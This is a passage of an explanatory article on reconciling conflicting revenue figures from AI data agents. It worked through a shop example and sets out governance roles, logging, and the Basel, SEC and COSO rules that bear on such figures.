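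| Definition | Before refunds | Minus refunds made in September | 20 |
| Joins | None | None | 0 |
| Permissions | All orders | All orders | 0 |
| Total | 450 | 280 | 170 |

Switching to UTC dates removes order O4 and reduces 450 to 300. Subtracting the refund of 30 September reduces it to 280.

**4. Confirm that the parts add up.** Here 150 + 20 = 170, so nothing is left to explain. If the parts came to 160, the checker would have to look for the cause of the other 10. Even a small gap between the figures needs this check, because two large differences in opposite directions can nearly cancel.

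The order of the changes can matter. Suppose O4 had also had a refund of 30, and the second manager's rule subtracted all refunds on September's orders. The figures would be 450 and 250. Changing the dates first would attribute 150 to the time zone and 50 to refunds. Starting with refunds would attribute 80 to refunds and 120 to the time zone, because O4's own refund would briefly count. Comparing individual records avoids this problem. The two original queries differ as follows:

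| Record | In the 450 | In the 280 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order O1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Order O2 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Order O4 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Refund on O2, 30 September | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Total | 450 | 280 | 170 |

In a real warehouse the checker would have the database list only the records that differ.

Step 2 matters because the second manager's 280 could also have come from a query that subtracts all refunds but ran before the refund of 5 October. On current data, that query would return 250, leaving a gap of 200 to explain (150 from the time zone and 50 from refunds). Someone who skipped the rerun would try to explain the wrong gap.

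**5. Ask the metric's owner which rule applies.** The reconciliation explains the gap but doesn't settle who is right. If the managers meant the shop's agreed metric `revenue`, which counts paid orders by UTC date before refunds, the official figure is 300, so the first manager's figure is 150 too high and the second's is 20 too low. In the Salesforce case, too, neither answer was the official one. Salesforce lists the causes of the gap but doesn't say how much each one explains, so a reader can't tell whether the list is complete.

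**6. Correcting figures already in use.** Someone has to replace both figures in any slides and planning documents, and tell anyone who based a decision on them. The organisation can also add the question to its private test, so that the system's next mistake on it shows up there.

Not every gap needs this much work. The Basel Committee considers an error material if it could have influenced the decision of someone using the report. If the stock order would be the same at 290 and 300, the managers can pick the official figure without investigating further.

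### Who answers for a figure

Attributing a wrong figure to the AI doesn't identify anyone who can fix the problem. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. The report comes from COSO, a private body funded by five US accounting, finance and audit associations, whose framework many companies use to design their financial controls. Under the Basel principles, both the business and IT sides should have data owners, and the business owner should keep data current and consistent with its definitions.

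For the shop, responsibility could look like this:

| Who | What they answer for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Metric owner (finance) | The rule for each metric, and notice of changes | Finance starts subtracting refunds and tells nobody |
| Table owner (operations) | Complete, current tables and the removal of old copies | `orders_sept` still lists O3 as paid |
| Agent owner (data team) | The model version, guidance files, tests and log | The agent reads `orders_sept` although the guidance names `orders` |
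| Person using the figure | What they meant to ask, and how they use the answer | A manager puts 450 in a board paper without mentioning New York dates |

Two teams can share responsibility for an error. If the agent returns 360 from the old copy of a table, operations should have removed that copy and the data team should have steered the agent away from it. Either step would prevent this mistake, but doing both also protects the analysts who write their own SQL. COSO advises separating the people who can change the AI's settings from those who approve its outputs, so the data team shouldn't also sign off figures for the board.

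#### One official figure

The shop needs a single official figure for each metric in anything that leaves the company, but the rule can be looser internally. The Basel principles tell banks to strive for one authoritative source for each type of risk, but a footnote allows several data models if the bank reconciles them automatically. The shop could therefore keep both `revenue` (300) and `net_revenue` (250), as long as they have different names and a daily check confirms that the difference equals the refunds on those orders.

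#### Notice of a changed definition

COSO recommends telling every team that depends on a rule before the rule changes and, where necessary, recording who has acknowledged the notice. It also suggests counting how many changes teams announced in advance, an easy way to check whether the policy works.

Changing a definition also affects comparisons with earlier figures. Suppose finance decides on 1 October that the shop's headline revenue will now subtract refunds. October's revenue is 150, and September's was reported as 300, so sales seem to have halved. Under the new rule, September's revenue was 250, so the fall is 40%. The shop should recalculate the old months when it announces the new rule, or show both versions for a while.

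#### A log that lets someone repeat the answer

For areas of significant impact, COSO recommends logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins. To repeat the shop's reconciliation, a checker would also need details of the database query. A useful entry would contain:

- the question, who asked it, when and in which app
- the SQL and the result
- the metric definition and guidance files the agent used, with their versions
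- the model's name and version
- the time of the data, and the account and permissions behind the query

Anthropic's Slack agent records much of this, so the data team can also find out who asked a question whose query scanned four terabytes. Peng and Zhao advise logging from the first day because nobody can add missing details to month-old conversations.

A log also holds sensitive information. A question such as "Which branch would save most if we closed it?" may be more confidential than its answer. The organisation therefore has to limit access to the log and decide how long to keep each entry. Someone who uses a figure in the annual accounts should save its entry with the other evidence rather than rely on a log whose entries are deleted after 90 days.

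### What existing rules require

Rules on accuracy and record-keeping mostly depend on what a figure is used for, and they apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model produced it.

#### Banks

The 2013 Basel principles cover the data that large banks use to manage risk, including data from processes they outsource. A bank that used a chatbot to calculate its total lending to one company would probably have to meet them. The main requirements for a figure of this kind are:

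- controls on risk data as strong as those on accounting data, including for anything that staff calculate in spreadsheets
- a "dictionary" that defines each concept the same way across the bank
- reconciliation of risk data with its sources, including the accounts where appropriate
- documentation of every process that combines risk data, whether automated or manual
- a list of the rules used to check reports, and a procedure for reporting and explaining errors

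Some countries haven't written the principles into their own rules, but supervisors can order a bank to fix its data, limit its risks or make it hold more capital.

In its January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, the Basel Committee describes banks' use of AI for risk data aggregation and reporting as early-stage and warns that the quality of the results depends on the quality of the data. The newsletter creates no new requirements. The Committee also notes that some banks still struggle to produce accurate reports on request, a task that a good data agent would make easier.

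#### Public companies in the United States

The Securities Exchange Act, as excerpted by the US Department of Justice, requires listed companies to keep books and records that "accurately and fairly" reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, and to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance about those transactions. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Management assessment of internal controls* in the U.S. Code) also requires management to state in an annual report that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting.

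These duties probably don't reach most chatbot answers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) argues that the first two provisions cover only accounting, not every record or control a business uses. On that reading, a casual question in Slack about September revenue creates no legal duty by itself, but reporting the same total in the annual accounts does. This is one firm's argument, not settled law.

Business metrics fall in between. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis* (2020) covers figures such as same-store sales that companies publish alongside their accounts. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, generally expects companies to define each metric clearly and explain how they calculate it, according to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020). According to a passage quoted by Mondaq, if a metric matters to investors, the company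 should consider whether its controls ensure "consistency as well as accuracy". If the method changes significantly, the company may also need to recalculate earlier figures, as in the shop's comparison of September and October. Under this guidance, a company would struggle to defend an "active users" figure taken straight from a chatbot if it couldn't produce the query.

#### COSO's guidance on AI

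COSO's document applies these ideas to AI most directly. COSO released it on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Its non-binding advice to companies is to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence, with more human checking where a mistake would do more harm.

Its most useful distinction is whether management relies on an AI system, meaning that the system's output is part of the evidence that a financial control works. Suppose the shop's accountant has to confirm each month that revenue in the accounts matches the orders database. If the accountant asks the agent for the database total and marks the check complete when it returns 300, the control relies on the agent. The shop should then keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version and enough evidence to show how the control worked. If the accountant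 uses the agent to find a likely total and then recalculates it from the orders, the control doesn't rely on the agent, and the shop can keep less.

COSO also advises asking whether generative AI is the right tool, since rule-based software is sometimes more reliable. A saved query is better for a monthly check like the accountant's, where the question never changes.

### Central control and flexibility

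Tight control can take away much of the reason for having a data agent. People like self-service because they can ask questions that nobody planned for. In a survey by Salesforce, which sells such tools, 94% of business leaders thought they would perform better with direct access to data in the programs they use most. If each new question needed a metric owner, an approved definition and a sign-off, users would have to wait for an analyst again.

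Anthropic limits its Slack agent to approved tables, which makes more sense in a shared channel, where people who don't know SQL may pass an answer on. OpenAI uses each person's own permissions, which covers many more questions but leaves more similar tables to choose between, so it is better for analysts who will look at the query. Neither company has published figures on how many conflicts its access rules cause.

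Even under the Basel principles, written for banks whose mistakes can threaten the financial system, banks should be able to answer unplanned questions and may make trade-offs for speed when requests about new risks are urgent. Those trade-offs must not materially affect decisions about risk, and the board should know about them. For the shop, that could mean letting anyone explore the data, with each answer marked as unofficial.

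An exploratory figure should get an owner and a definition when a second team starts to use it or when someone wants to send it outside the company. The log can help find these cases because it shows which questions several teams ask and which ones produce different figures. If the shop's log shows twelve questions about September revenue with four different answers, finance should define that metric before a rarely requested one, such as average basket size on rainy days.

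A mistake in a central rule affects everyone, so each metric also needs an easy way for users to challenge it, such as a link to the owner next to the answer. The banks' experience suggests that defining everything at once is risky. Most were still short of full compliance six years after their deadline, even though supervisors had the power to penalise them. Anthropic recommends starting with a handful of agreed datasets, a few dozen test questions and a short guidance file. For most organisations, assigning owners to the five or ten metrics reported to the board would be a reasonable first target.
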